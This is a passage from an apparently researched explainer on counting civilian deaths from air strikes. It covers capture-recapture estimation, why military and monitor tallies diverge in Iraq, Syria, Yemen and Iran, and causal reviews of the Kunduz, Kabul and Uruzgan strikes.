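All these methods miss people whose deaths nobody reported. Statisticians can estimate the number missed by comparing two lists of the dead, using capture-recapture, a technique biologists developed to count animals.

The numbers in this example are invented. After a month of bombing, one group has collected 200 names from hospitals (list A), and another has collected 150 from funeral notices (list B). Sixty people appear on both, so the lists together name 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 people. List B includes 60 of the 200 people on list A, or 30 percent. If it also includes 30 percent of everyone who died, then its 150 names are 30 percent of the total:

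N = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

That leaves about 210 people on neither list. Even if everything else is right, chance alone gives the estimated total a 95 percent range of roughly 420 to 580.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on list A doesn't change a person's chance of being on list B. It also assumes that staff matched the names correctly and that all the dead had an equal chance of getting onto a given list. The next table shows what happens when these assumptions fail. In every row, the true toll is 500 and the lists still have 200 and 150 names.

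| What goes wrong (invented numbers) | Names on both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 500 |
| The second group copies some names from the hospitals | 100 | 300 |
| The groups work mainly in different parts of the city | 30 | 1,000 |
| Staff miss ten matches because of different spellings | 50 | 600 |
| Staff wrongly match 15 pairs of different people | 75 | 400 |
| Both groups find deaths in the centre more easily than in the suburbs | 82 | 366 |

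The overlap is at the bottom of the fraction, so if it is too large, the estimate is too small, and vice versa. In the last row, half of the dead are in the centre. List A has 160 people from there and 40 from the suburbs, while list B has 120 and 30. An analyst who estimated each area separately and added the results would get about 490, very close to the truth, but would first have to realise that location was the problem. Families with no survivors may be missing from every list, and dividing the data would not correct for that. False entries also distort the estimate. If list A had 220 names because it included 20 people who were still alive, the estimate would rise to 550.

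Two-list estimates of war deaths are probably more often too low than too high, because a well-known person who dies in an accessible place tends to appear on every list. With three or more lists, statisticians can correct for some of this. Using several lists, the UN human rights office estimated in 2022 that about 307,000 civilians had died in ten years of war in Syria. Only about 143,000 of those deaths were individually documented. But an estimate can't identify the people missing from the lists or show who killed them, and it depends on how the original lists separated civilians from fighters. The same two-list arithmetic would work for two databases of AI incidents, though the result would be too low if both took their cases from the same newspapers.

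### What outsiders cannot see

Without cockpit video or strike logs, a monitor can often show that a bomb hit a house but not what the crew believed about the people inside. This makes it hard to tell misidentification from collateral damage. Establishing whether AI was involved is even harder. HRA and Airwars cite a US military spokesperson who said that the use of AI in targeting may not be traceable afterwards. If so, even the military's own investigators might not be able to find out.

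Monitors also depend on local reporting, which can become scarce or come under one side's control. The Yemen Data Project warns that independent sources are disappearing from territory held by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country, and that it may stop publishing casualty data if the data become consistently unreliable. Casualties also become harder to document when newer events draw attention away. The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* describes this happening after Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025, which were followed by a violent crackdown on protests and then a new war.

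The government under attack may exaggerate civilian deaths or hide military ones, and the attacker would usually prefer a low number. To guard against this, HRA requires two independent sources for each incident and keeps official Iranian figures out of its verified counts. The Yemen Data Project records the lowest reported toll unless a human rights group on the ground has verified a different one. Both groups aim for a reliable minimum, so a newspaper that reports their figures as the full death toll will usually understate the number killed.

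Early figures can still be too high. In March 2026, the HRA and Airwars brief reported at least 168 children killed at Minab. By July, *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* (2026), from the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, gave a total of 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. In September, the UN mission also reported at least 156 deaths.

Monitors disagree most about who was a civilian. Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026) covers the whole 2026 war, yet HRA had already counted 1,443 civilian deaths by 23 March, more than two weeks before the ceasefire. The two groups may have learned of different deaths, or classified some of the same people differently. HRA's news agency, HRANA, lists a death as undetermined when it can't tell whether the person was a civilian.

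Police officers are especially hard to classify. In a record from western Iran in June 2025, Airwars counted a police sergeant and a police major as civilians. On the same day, a strike in Tehran killed a 27-year-old nurse who also served in a police special unit. Sources said he had been "on the front lines". A note dated May 2026 marks his record as withdrawn because he appeared to have been a militant, but the archive still listed his death under both categories, as zero or one civilian deaths and zero or one military deaths.

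## Why do official and outside counts differ?

Official and outside counts differ partly because of disputes over who was a civilian, but much of the gap arises before anyone considers that question. In the war against the Islamic State, Airwars estimated that the US-led coalition had probably killed at least 8,168 civilians, while the coalition accepted responsibility for 1,417. Both totals come from Responsible Statecraft's *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths*, which examines what the coalition did with information Airwars had sent it.

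A death has to pass six filters to reach an official total. Someone has to notice it, and the news has to reach the military. Staff then have to match the report to a strike in their records, judge it more likely than not that the strike caused the harm, and classify the person killed as a civilian. The command then has to publish the result. Every filter removes some cases, so the total can be far too low even if no single filter is very strict and nobody lies.

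### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air force harms civilians in 100 incidents in a year. Relatives, reporters or crews notice 80 of them, and reports of 60 reach the officials who assess them. The officials match 45 of these to a strike. They judge that the strike probably killed or injured people in 24 of the 45, but conclude that the victims in four of the 24 were fighters. They accept and publish the remaining 20.

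An outside monitor lists all 80 incidents that anyone noticed. It also wrongly attributes ten attacks by others to the air force, so its list has 90 incidents, 70 more than the official list.

| Step (invented numbers) | Incidents left | Incidents removed | Part of the gap of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| The military receives a report | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Staff match it to a strike | 45 | 15 | 15 |
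| Assessors judge harm more likely than not | 24 | 21 | 21 |
| Assessors count the victims as civilians | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| The command publishes the result | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The monitor blames the wrong force | | | 10 |

The 20 incidents that nobody noticed don't contribute to the gap between the air force's count of 20 and the monitor's count of 90, because they are missing from both lists. The monitor's ten errors explain a seventh of the gap. A spokesman who found all ten could truthfully say that the monitor's list contained errors, but the air force would still have missed 80 of its 100 incidents. Averaging the two counts would give 55, which leaves out almost half of the incidents.

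Repairing one filter recovers fewer cases than that filter removed, because the later filters still apply. If all 80 noticed incidents reached the military and the later filters let through the same proportions, the official count would rise only from 20 to about 27. If assessors instead accepted every matched case as probable harm, it would rise to about 38. With these numbers, a better online reporting form would help much less than better judgement of the reports already received.

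If people also report the ten misattributed attacks to the military, staff will find no matching strike and will correctly reject those reports. The matching step then produces 25 rejections, of which ten are right and 15 are wrong. Someone who knows only that the air force rejected 25 reports can't tell which rejections were right.

### Starting from the bombed sites

Most counts begin with a report of harm. For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) began with bombed sites, so they could find deaths that nobody had reported. The two journalists visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017, soon after the Islamic State had lost the territory (The Week, *US-led coalition has killed Iraqi civilians at rate 31 times higher*). They found that about one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian. The coalition's own data showed civilian deaths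 in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157 (cited in Democracy Now!, 2017), so the journalists' rate was 31 times the coalition's.

The two rates cover different strikes, however. The journalists worked in parts of the north that the Islamic State had held, while the coalition's figure covers the whole country, presumably including many attacks on isolated positions where no civilians lived. So it would be unsafe to apply the one-in-five rate to all 14,000 strikes and conclude that 2,800 killed civilians. But the places the journalists visited would have to be extremely unrepresentative to produce a ratio of 31 if the coalition had not seriously undercounted.

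When a military mistakes a home for an enemy target, the same mistake can make it less likely to notice the civilians it killed. Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) describes one such case. In September 2015, the coalition bombed the home of Basim Razzo in Mosul and killed four members of his family. Officials later admitted that the coalition had mistaken the house for an Islamic State headquarters. A crew that believes it has hit a headquarters has little reason to report dead civilians.

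The gap was wider in the Syrian city of Raqqa. In April 2019, Amnesty International and Airwars attributed more than 1,600 civilian deaths to the coalition's campaign to capture the city between June and October 2017. The coalition had accepted 159, about a tenth of that number, compared with about a sixth of Airwars' figure for the whole war. Heavy bombardment probably made the matching step harder, since relatives might know what day a family's house collapsed but not which of several nearby explosions destroyed it.

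### Why the coalition rejected reports

In 2021 the *New York Times* published more than 1,300 of the coalition's assessments, obtained through a long lawsuit, with a series by Khan known as the Civilian Casualty Files. Until then outsiders usually knew that the coalition had rejected a report, but seldom why. The coalition had asked Airwars for more details about 91 incidents between December 2016 and October 2017, and Airwars could match 70 of its answers to the released files. According to Responsible Statecraft, the coalition had accepted three of those 70 cases and declared the other 67 "non-credible".

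An initial assessment was a series of yes-or-no boxes, and a single "no" was enough to end it. In 63 of the 70 cases, the coalition went no further than this assessment. At least 18 times, staff had already rejected the report before Airwars replied, and the files don't show that they reopened any of those cases. In other cases, Airwars couldn't tell from local reports which victims had died in which of several places. The coalition closed 15 such cases without searching all the areas.

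One of the 18 concerned a strike near a roundabout in Tabaqa, west of Raqqa, on 30 April 2017. Local sources reported three civilians dead and up to 18 wounded. In November the coalition asked Airwars for coordinates. Airwars sent a satellite image marking a 350-by-260-metre area, but coalition staff had already closed the case because the claim was too vague to justify a search for strikes. A year later, the coalition announced that it had too little information about the time and place.

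In Mosul, strikes on 3 January 2017 reportedly killed up to 22 civilians. The coalition asked which casualties occurred in each of three neighbourhoods, and Airwars gave the exact time and coordinates of a strike in one of them, Ma'moon. The coalition then rejected the report, saying it had carried out no strikes in Mushayrifa, one of the other two. It's unclear whether anyone checked Ma'moon.

Physical evidence didn't always lead the coalition to accept a report either. On 28 April 2017, a strike on a house killed 15 members of the Dalo family, including five children under ten, and three members of another family. Human Rights Watch later found the remains of a Hellfire missile, a type made by an American company, but the coalition still rated the case non-credible.

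Airwars was hardly a neutral auditor, since it was judging how well a partner had used its help. The coalition asked for help with cases in which it lacked details, and these were probably harder than average, so three in 70 shouldn't be read as its overall acceptance rate. The reasons for closing the cases are better evidence, because they come from the coalition's own files. The coalition used the same label for claims that staff had checked and found false and for claims too vague to justify a search, even though the vague claims could still be true.

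Official and outside counts can differ even when an incident passes every filter. Airwars gave the coalition coordinates for several locations in Tabaqa that aircraft had reportedly hit on 21 March 2017, and the coalition found three matching strikes in its database. It accepted that two of them had harmed civilians, but it counted only one death and one injury, while local people had reported between 10 and 20 deaths.

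### Yemen: the same strikes, nearly the same numbers

Between 15 March and 6 May 2025, US forces bombed Houthi-held territory in Yemen. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) lists 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in three strikes. In February 2026, Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents, all of which it had learned about from non-governmental organisations.

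Most outside totals are higher than the official one. The Yemen Data Project counted at least 238 civilians killed and 467 injured. Airwars counted at least 224 killed, according to Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025* (2025). Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni group that visited several of the sites and interviewed survivors and other witnesses, reported 208 killed and 341 injured in *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026). One outside count may be lower than the official one. Yeni Yemen's *International Report* attributes a count of 131 civilians among 515 dead to ACLED, a project that collects data on conflicts, but this is a second-hand account.

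These totals suggest a dispute about how many people died. Comparing the figures strike by strike gives a different impression.

| Civilians killed | Department of War | Airwars |
|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 3–4 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | at least 84 |
| Saada detention centre, 28 April | 68 | 68 |
| All other strikes in the campaign | none accepted so far | about 69 |
| Total | 153 | at least 224 |

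For the three strikes that the military accepted, the two sides differ by two or three deaths. Nearly all the rest of the gap comes from strikes for which the military had not published a finding of civilian harm. According to Airwars (2025), one of these hit four homes in the Thaqban area of Sanaa on 27 April and killed at least 11 civilians, eight of them children. It may be among the 15 incidents under assessment, which the department doesn't identify.

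The close agreement is also some evidence against the suspicion that people in Houthi territory inflate their tolls. The evidence is limited because the military may have finished the clearest cases first. The department notes that nobody visited the sites or interviewed witnesses for any of the three cases. It relied on intelligence, imagery and open sources, so its figures may be partly based on the local ones.

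Published figures can also contain errors. For the Saada strike, the department's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but its text reverses the two numbers. The table's death count matches the one in Airwars' *U.S. Forces in Yemen* and is consistent with the department's total. Using the text's death count instead would make the official total 132.

### Who counts, and when

For the 6 April strike, the official count is higher than the outside one. Missiles destroyed the home of a tribal leader, Sheikh Saleh al-Suhaili, and killed four of his children. Several sources described the adult son, Jalal, as a civilian, and one said he studied computer science in Tehran. An anti-Houthi account published a picture of a billboard that called him a lieutenant colonel in the Houthi interior ministry, but nobody could establish whether the picture was authentic. Airwars therefore recorded three or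 four civilian deaths. The department recorded five and doesn't explain who the fifth person was.

Deciding who counts as a civilian can also remove every death from the official count. In September 2025 US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific whose crews the administration called "narco-terrorists". The department reports no civilian casualties from its operations in that region in 2025. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reports that the boat strikes killed more than 120 civilians that year. Both sides agree that people died. They disagree mainly about whether suspected drug smugglers are civilians, a legal question that better video wouldn't settle. Some of the facts are also in doubt, since a senior Pentagon officer reportedly said in a classified briefing that the first attack may have killed victims of human trafficking.

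Official totals also depend heavily on when someone checks them. In December 2025, Airwars' page on Yemen listed only 13 civilian deaths that the United States had accepted in all its years of operations there. The annual report added 153 earlier deaths the following summer, bringing the total to 166. The same report lists eight civilian deaths from a January 2018 operation at Al Baghdadi, Iraq. While these cases were pending, readers of the official figures could not distinguish them from cases in which no civilian had been harmed.

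Outside totals can change just as much depending on which grades are included. On the same page, Airwars gave a range of 443 to 642 civilian deaths in Yemen for incidents it graded "confirmed" or "fair". Adding the weakly sourced and contested incidents raises the range to 542 to 828. A newspaper could correctly attribute either range to Airwars.

Some of the gap may come from comparing different things. The department's annual report covers only weapons that US forces operated, whereas the coalition in Iraq and Syria reports the casualties it caused jointly, without saying which country was responsible. Comparing an American total with an outside count for the whole coalition would therefore exaggerate the gap.

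### Iran: cases that have barely entered the chain

In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators of "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used against Iran. That investigation concerned the school in Minab. Cooper also dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said that the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). By July Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran, but Central Command told The Intercept that month that it had nothing new to report.

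Dividing one by 13,629 would mean very little, because several munitions can hit the same building and most probably hit military targets without harming a civilian. Cooper was talking about investigations, so he may have left out reports at the earlier assessment stage. Airwars' incidents also include Israeli strikes.

Still, those uncertainties can't explain a count of one. Airwars' *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026) lists at least 130 incidents by 23 March. Even if Israel had carried out 90% of them, the United States would account for at least 13.

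Under the department's own rules, assessors are supposed to use outside sources, which weakens Cooper's point about corroboration. His command had also accepted reports of civilian harm from three strikes in Yemen without visiting a site or interviewing a witness. Staffing is a more likely obstacle, because cuts had left only one person to do this work at his headquarters. One official told The Intercept that the backlog from Iran would probably last several years. Until someone assesses these reports, the military has neither accepted nor rejected them, so a low official count is not evidence that they are false.

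### What the military can see

The military's strike records and video give it an advantage over outsiders. The Department of War argues that press reports and interviews can be valuable but are sometimes incomplete or inaccurate on their own, and that its assessments add planning data and intelligence. It also instructs assessors to consider whether an enemy is spreading disinformation. These points are reasonable, because a monitor who sees a ruined house and reads the names of the dead can't know whether three of them were commanders in a meeting, and the government under attack has reason to hide that they were.

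Outsiders can also blame the wrong force. On the evening of 20 April 2025, an explosion in a crowded market in the Furwa neighbourhood of Sanaa killed 13 or 14 people. The Houthis' television channel blamed the United States, as did most other sources. According to several local accounts, a Houthi air-defence missile had fallen back on the city. The US military denied responsibility, and one spokesman said the nearest American strike was five kilometres away.

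The public evidence didn't settle the matter. Another US spokesman pointed to videos of missile fragments with Arabic writing in the market, but the video the *New York Times* found in an initial review came from somewhere else. Anti-Houthi accounts circulated what they said were a Houthi leader's exact words ordering the launch, but there was no way to check them. So there was plausible propaganda on both sides. Airwars collected 67 sources and graded the incident "contested". Simply counting sources would have led it to blame the United States, which might well have been wrong.

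The misattributed attacks in the worked example are cases like this one. They justify some official rejections, but not the rejection of the Mosul report. An outsider had supplied exact coordinates for that report, and the stated reason for rejecting it concerned a different neighbourhood.

### How to tell a true rejection from a missed case

A search that finds nothing is good evidence only if it would probably have found something had the report been true. Suppose a report seems 60 percent likely to be true before anyone checks it, and suppose a false report never matches a strike (these numbers are invented too). Staff search a log that would reveal the strike 95 percent of the time, and find nothing. The probability that the report is true falls to about 7 percent:

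P = (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.07

That rejection is well founded. But if staff would miss the strike half the time, because they skip some of the possible locations or the log has too many mistakes, the probability falls only from 60 to 43 percent. Suppose instead that they find a strike on a building, and the video shows no civilians. If the video would look the same in 90 percent of the strikes that kill people indoors, the probability drops only from 60 to 57 percent, so the assessors have learned almost nothing from the video.

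When the military reports that no strike matches an allegation, it could state which area and hours staff searched, whether they included artillery and allied aircraft, and how far away the nearest strike was. The five-kilometre figure for Furwa is the right kind of detail, but it would be more convincing if published with the strike log. A fragment from the market itself, with a record of who collected it, or radar data on a Houthi launch that evening would test the claim independently.

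If there was a strike but assessors saw no civilians, they would need to establish how long anyone had watched the building, whether people could have been inside unseen, and whether relatives, death certificates or hospital records confirm the reported names. If the dispute is over whether someone was a civilian, as with Jalal al-Suhaili, his employment or university records would help, or intelligence on what he did for the Houthis.

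Much of this evidence is secret, but the military could at least publish the step at which each rejected report failed. It could also have people who hadn't worked on the original assessments recheck a random sample of the rejected reports, with access to both the classified records and the witnesses. This would give an estimate of how often reports are wrongly rejected, which can't be calculated from the official or outside totals.

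Reviewing a strike again can uncover deaths that were missed earlier. US Africa Command had acknowledged that a strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018 killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent new information, the command re-examined the footage with new methods and interviewed more people who knew about the strike. In 2025 it concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy.

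## What causes do reviews find behind mistaken strikes?

Africa Command corrected the death toll when it accepted that its strike near El Burr had also killed a teenage boy, but a correct toll doesn't explain why a crew fired or what might have stopped them. In the best-known classification of the causes, Lewis and Ilachinski sorted CNA's pooled cases into two kinds of misidentification and three kinds of collateral damage. Any of the five could account for the deaths of the family in the pickup truck.

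| Kind of harm | What happens | How the family might have died |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification: misperception | Civilians look or behave like a threat | The crew sees shovels and thinks the parents are planting a bomb |
| Misidentification: misassociation | The attacker attaches correct information to the wrong people | The crew follows a fighter's truck, loses it in traffic and picks up the family's truck instead |
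| Collateral damage: anticipated harm | The commander expects civilian deaths and judges them proportionate | A fighter is driving, and the commander knows his family is with him |
| Collateral damage: unanticipated presence | Nobody notices the civilians before the strike | A fighter is driving, and nobody has seen the children in the back |
| Collateral damage: unanticipated effects | The weapon misses, or its effects spread further than expected | The crew hits a fighter's truck full of explosives, and the blast kills the family in the next one |

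The reporter's photographs might look much the same in all five cases, but the remedies differ. If drone operators widen the camera's view before they fire, they may notice children approaching the truck, but they will still fire if they think the parents are bombers. Some strikes also belong in two categories, such as the 2017 Mosul strike, where neither the families nor the explosives in the building were visible from outside.

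Most of the harm that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed was unforeseen. A leading cause in recent US operations was people and vehicles moving into the target area at the last moment. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, which makes new arrivals harder to see.

Lewis and Ilachinski don't rank the five kinds, but misidentification probably deserves the most attention. More accurate weapons don't prevent it. Between 2006 and 2008, international forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian harm without recognising how common misidentification was, and the number of incidents kept rising.

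*Mistakes in War* has a very similar list, which separates misidentification, undetected civilians, secondary explosions, people who arrive after the weapon is released, and errors in judging proportionality. The agreement is encouraging, though both lists rest partly on what the military chose to record. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* later divided the causes more finely, into 12 "pathways".

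### What one investigation cannot show

An investigator who studies a single strike can reconstruct what happened but has nothing to compare it with. In Afghanistan, forces stopped firing warning shots at checkpoints because a few had harmed civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm then rose overall, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to get a driver's attention. Anyone investigating just one of the warning-shot incidents might well have recommended ending the shots.

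As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 drivers miss all the other signals to stop. If soldiers fire warning shots, stray bullets kill two drivers, and the soldiers kill five more who still don't stop. Without warning shots, the soldiers kill 20. An investigator would correctly say that warning shots killed the first two drivers, but banning warning shots would raise the total deaths from seven to 20.

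Reviewing cases together also showed that aircraft sent to rescue troops under fire sometimes kept attacking after the danger had passed, without the approval that an ordinary attack required. After analysts found this repeatedly, commanders issued guidance that a self-defence strike must not turn into an offensive one. Reviewed alone, any one of these cases might have looked like an understandable misjudgement in battle.

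CNA's analysts also calculated a rate by dividing the number of strikes that harmed civilians by the total number of strikes, which the file on a single incident doesn't contain. In January 2011 they noticed that the rates for several types of operation were rising and alerted headquarters. Headquarters changed its procedures, and the rates came back down. A rate can also change because the enemy changes tactics or the fighting moves to a city, so the fall doesn't prove that the new procedures worked.

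The typology describes the kind of mistake but not why nobody caught it. Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, identify four failures that recur across CNA's cases:

- Someone knows a fact that would have stopped the attack, but the people deciding never hear it.
- The attackers know too little about where civilians are and what the buildings are for.
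- People act on assumptions without evidence.
- Nobody considers a safer option that was available.

They compare these failures to holes in slices of Swiss cheese, since an accident happens only when the holes in several safeguards line up. But nearly all the cases in CNA's collection went wrong, so it can't show how often the same failures occur in strikes that harm nobody. If crews act on untested assumptions in most successful strikes too, the assumptions alone don't explain the failures.

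### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

Early on 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship destroyed the main building of a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Army investigators counted at least 30 dead. MSF reported 42 deaths, including 14 of its staff (Doctors Without Borders, 2016).

Few strikes have left such a full public record. According to US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2016), a team under Major General William Hickman visited the hospital and interviewed more than 65 witnesses. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) describes the error almost minute by minute, although officials blacked out names and many of the times.

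The MSF hospital in Kunduz had been on the military's no-strike list for almost a year. As the Taliban took the city, MSF also sent the hospital's location to several headquarters, and the coordinates were correct, according to a CENTCOM summary memo. At least 35 people received them by email, but the gunship's crew did not. The crew took off 69 minutes early to help American troops under attack, without getting their usual briefing or loading the no-strike list, according to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*. On the way to Kunduz, a communications system failed, so headquarters could no longer send them some kinds of information.

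American special forces had been fighting in and around the city for almost four days with little rest. That night, their Afghan partners planned to raid an Afghan intelligence compound that the US ground commander believed the Taliban held. He couldn't see it from his position. His air controller radioed the coordinates to the gunship, but the crew had taken defensive measures against a threat from the ground, which made their sensors less accurate. The coordinates led the crew to an empty field. They searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. They asked whether it was the right compound, and about 15 seconds later the controller said it was.

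The crew then nearly discovered the mistake. When they were directly over the city, one of them entered the coordinates again and saw a different compound, which was the real target. The navigator asked for a description, and the controller said the target had an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a northern gate with a covered overhang, whereas the vehicle gate at the real target was on the south. After discussing whether the overhang could count as an arch, the crew decided that the hospital was the target. One of them later wrote that they had known this with "100% certainty".

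The crew saw nine people there and could not tell whether any of them was carrying anything. The controller replied at once that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine were hostile. When he asked the crew to "soften the target", one of them complained that he was being very vague. They asked several more questions, mostly about what to hit and with which weapons, but never asked whether the ground commander could see the building.

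The commander heard automatic gunfire, thought the Afghan convoy was under attack near its target, and authorised the strike. The convoy was actually at the airfield, about nine kilometres away. As the gunship opened fire, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to a higher headquarters, but nobody there acknowledged them or read them back.

The gunship fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes, beginning at 2.08. At 2.19, MSF's representative phoned the special operations headquarters to say that aircraft were bombing the hospital. Officers there asked the crew for their coordinates, then asked whether they were hitting the trauma centre to the south of their target. The crew said they were not, and that all their fire was landing in and around the T-shaped building. Both sides still thought the hospital was somewhere else. An officer matched the coordinates to the hospital at 2.33, and the crew fired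 their last round at 2.37. A drone might have given headquarters another view, but it had spent most of the night watching a prison in the south of the city because officers thought the Afghans were going there.

Some of these details changed in later accounts. Lewis and colleagues say the attack lasted 75 minutes and that the crew mistook armed guards for fighters, but the crew's recorded conversation does not support the claim about the guards. An analyst who relied on this shorter account would list mistaking guards for fighters as one of the causes.

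A similar case from the Iraq war suggests that the verbal confusion at Kunduz was more than bad luck. In April 2003, a ground controller told an American pilot that the enemy was at a T-intersection. It was really a crossroads, but the controller could see only three of its arms. The pilot found a T-intersection with troops beside it, and the controller approved the attack, thinking they meant the same place. The troops were American special forces and their Kurdish allies. The strike killed 19 Kurdish fighters and civilians. In both cases, two people used the same words to describe different places and had no way to compare what they were seeing.

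### Whether they broke the rules, and why they thought they were right

On the morning after the Kunduz strike, an officer reviewed the gunship's recording with a military lawyer and believed the crew had followed the rules of engagement, because they had confirmed the target and obtained the ground commander's authority. Hickman instead found that the ground commander and the aircraft commander had both violated the rules, since nobody at the compound had shown hostile intent. He also found that each had a duty to know the building was protected.

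Both reviewers were judging conduct, which an army has to do, but a finding that someone had a duty to know doesn't explain why he didn't. To explain that, an investigator has to work out how the situation looked to the people in it. The ground commander had been under attack from the west of the city for two days. He heard gunfire from roughly the right direction, his Afghan partners asked him to "strike now", and the descriptions from the gunship seemed to match the partners' own. The gunship crew had asked about the building and received a confident yes. The controller had also mentioned what "your sensor is on right now", which gave the impression that he could see their video.

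The crew thought the people on the ground had seen the building, but the people on the ground were relying on the crew to find it. Each confirmation from the ground made the crew more confident, although the people there were only repeating an Afghan description of a building that no American on the ground could see.

The two approaches also lead to different remedies. If people broke the rules because they didn't understand them, training is the obvious answer, and CENTCOM reported that more than 9,000 personnel had extra training after Kunduz. But Hickman's team had found that service members at every level had already been trained on the rules, and many still couldn't explain them. The team also learned that the approval process for operations didn't require planners to consult the no-strike list. Headquarters soon changed that process, and the military began loading the list onto aircraft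 before take-off. These changes address the conditions in which tired crews make decisions, but they help only if someone checks the target's coordinates against the list.

The officer who orders an inquiry can narrow its findings, even when the inquiry was thorough. Hickman blamed leadership failures at many levels over days, hours and minutes. General John Campbell accepted his findings about poor risk management and thin planning, but rejected several other general findings as unrelated to the "proximate cause" of the strike. Officials blacked out the rejected passages, so outsiders can't tell whether Campbell was right. Proximate cause is a poor standard for learning, because it rarely includes decisions made days earlier in a headquarters.

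### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Shortly before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at the city's airport. US forces reasonably feared another attack and were using drones to look for the next attacker. Lewis and colleagues describe how analysts picked out a car of a type mentioned in intelligence reports and followed it across the city. It stopped at several places they associated with past or suspected attackers, including what they took to be an Islamic State safe house, where the driver handed over a black bag. Analysts thought containers in the car might hold explosives. When the driver stopped at a house, commanders judged that he posed an imminent threat to the airport and approved a strike. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, including relatives who were walking towards the car.

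The military at first judged the strike a success. Over the next few weeks, it emerged that the driver worked for an aid organisation funded by the United States and had spent several hours that day at one of the organisation's buildings. The US Agency for International Development knew the organisation's locations, but nobody involved in the targeting did. The driver had also visited a police station under Taliban control, which would have been odd for an Islamic State bomber because the two groups were enemies.

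The Air Force inspector general, who reviewed the strike, found inaccurate interpretation, incomplete information, a lack of high-resolution video and confirmation bias, according to Margulies in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*. Lewis and colleagues add that people misunderstood the level of confidence in the intelligence. Such a misunderstanding can do further damage because, as *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* notes, people who are wrongly confident in an identification won't take the precautions they would have taken if they had doubts.

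A person can make an avoidable mistake without breaking the law. Margulies gives the example of a planner who has only low-resolution video because the military managed its supplies badly. The planner has broken no law unless a reasonable commander would have considered the picture too vague to use. Investigators looking into whether the planner broke the law would have little reason to ask why better equipment was missing.

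### Is confirmation bias enough of an explanation?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, even when it is neutral or points the other way. It fits the Kabul strike well, because a bomber might carry containers, hand over a bag and drive around for hours, but delivery drivers and aid workers do these things too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts start with a 10 percent suspicion that a driver is a bomber, which is odds of 1 to 9. They see four separate clues, each 1.5 times as likely if he is a bomber as if he isn't. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 four times gives about 5 to 9, or 36 percent. Biased analysts who treat each clue as five times as likely would reach 99 percent from the same video. Both groups then learn that the driver has spent hours at an aid office, which is 18 times as likely if he is innocent as if he is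 a bomber. The careful analysts' estimate falls from 36 to 3 percent, while the biased analysts' estimate falls only from 99 to 79 percent.

In this example, the bias and the missing fact both do great damage. If the analysts had known the office's address, they would have had reason to hesitate despite their bias, unless they explained the office away too. Blaming only confirmation bias would leave out that another part of their own government had the address.

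Bias explains Kunduz less well, because the crew did look for contrary evidence. They noticed that the coordinates led to a field, entered them again, found the right building and asked how to tell the two apart. Bias may have helped people mistake an overhang for an arch, but the larger problem was that every answer came from people who couldn't see either building. More open-minded questions to the same controller might have produced the same answers, while checking the target against the no-strike list would not have depended on him.

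Bias can also come from people's information and procedures. Surveillance analysts usually have better records of suspected enemy locations than of clinics and aid offices, so a driver's route tends to look suspicious even to a fair-minded analyst. At checkpoints, American forces often treated drivers as threats for not responding to warnings they may not have seen or understood. Lewis and colleagues trace this partly to the official definition of the procedure, which was written for defeating a known threat rather than for finding out whether someone was a threat.

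Warning people about bias is therefore a weak remedy unless the way they make decisions also changes. In 2011 the commander in Afghanistan told his forces to assume that civilians were present unless they could establish otherwise. Under that order, seeing nobody outside a house was no longer enough to treat it as empty, even though the forces' biases remained.

### Four questions for a causal review

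Reviewers are less likely to settle for "confirmation bias" as the explanation if they ask what people believed, what evidence they had, who could have corrected them, and why that didn't happen. A February 2010 attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in which American helicopters fired on three vehicles and killed 27 civilians, shows what the answers can look like.

The ground commander believed the vehicles were close by and about to attack his troops. The evidence was an intercepted message telling fighters to gather, hide their weapons and wait for daylight. The equipment that intercepted the message could not locate its source, and a drone crew connected the message with the vehicles after noticing them on the road.

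An analyst watching the drone's video could have corrected the commander, because the video showed at least one child and vehicles heading away from the troops. Anyone with a good map could have done the same, since the mountain roads gave the convoy no way to circle back. But the analyst reported to the drone crew, not the troops, and the crew described the convoy as "flanking" the American position. The commander ordered the attack without knowing about the child or which way the vehicles were going.

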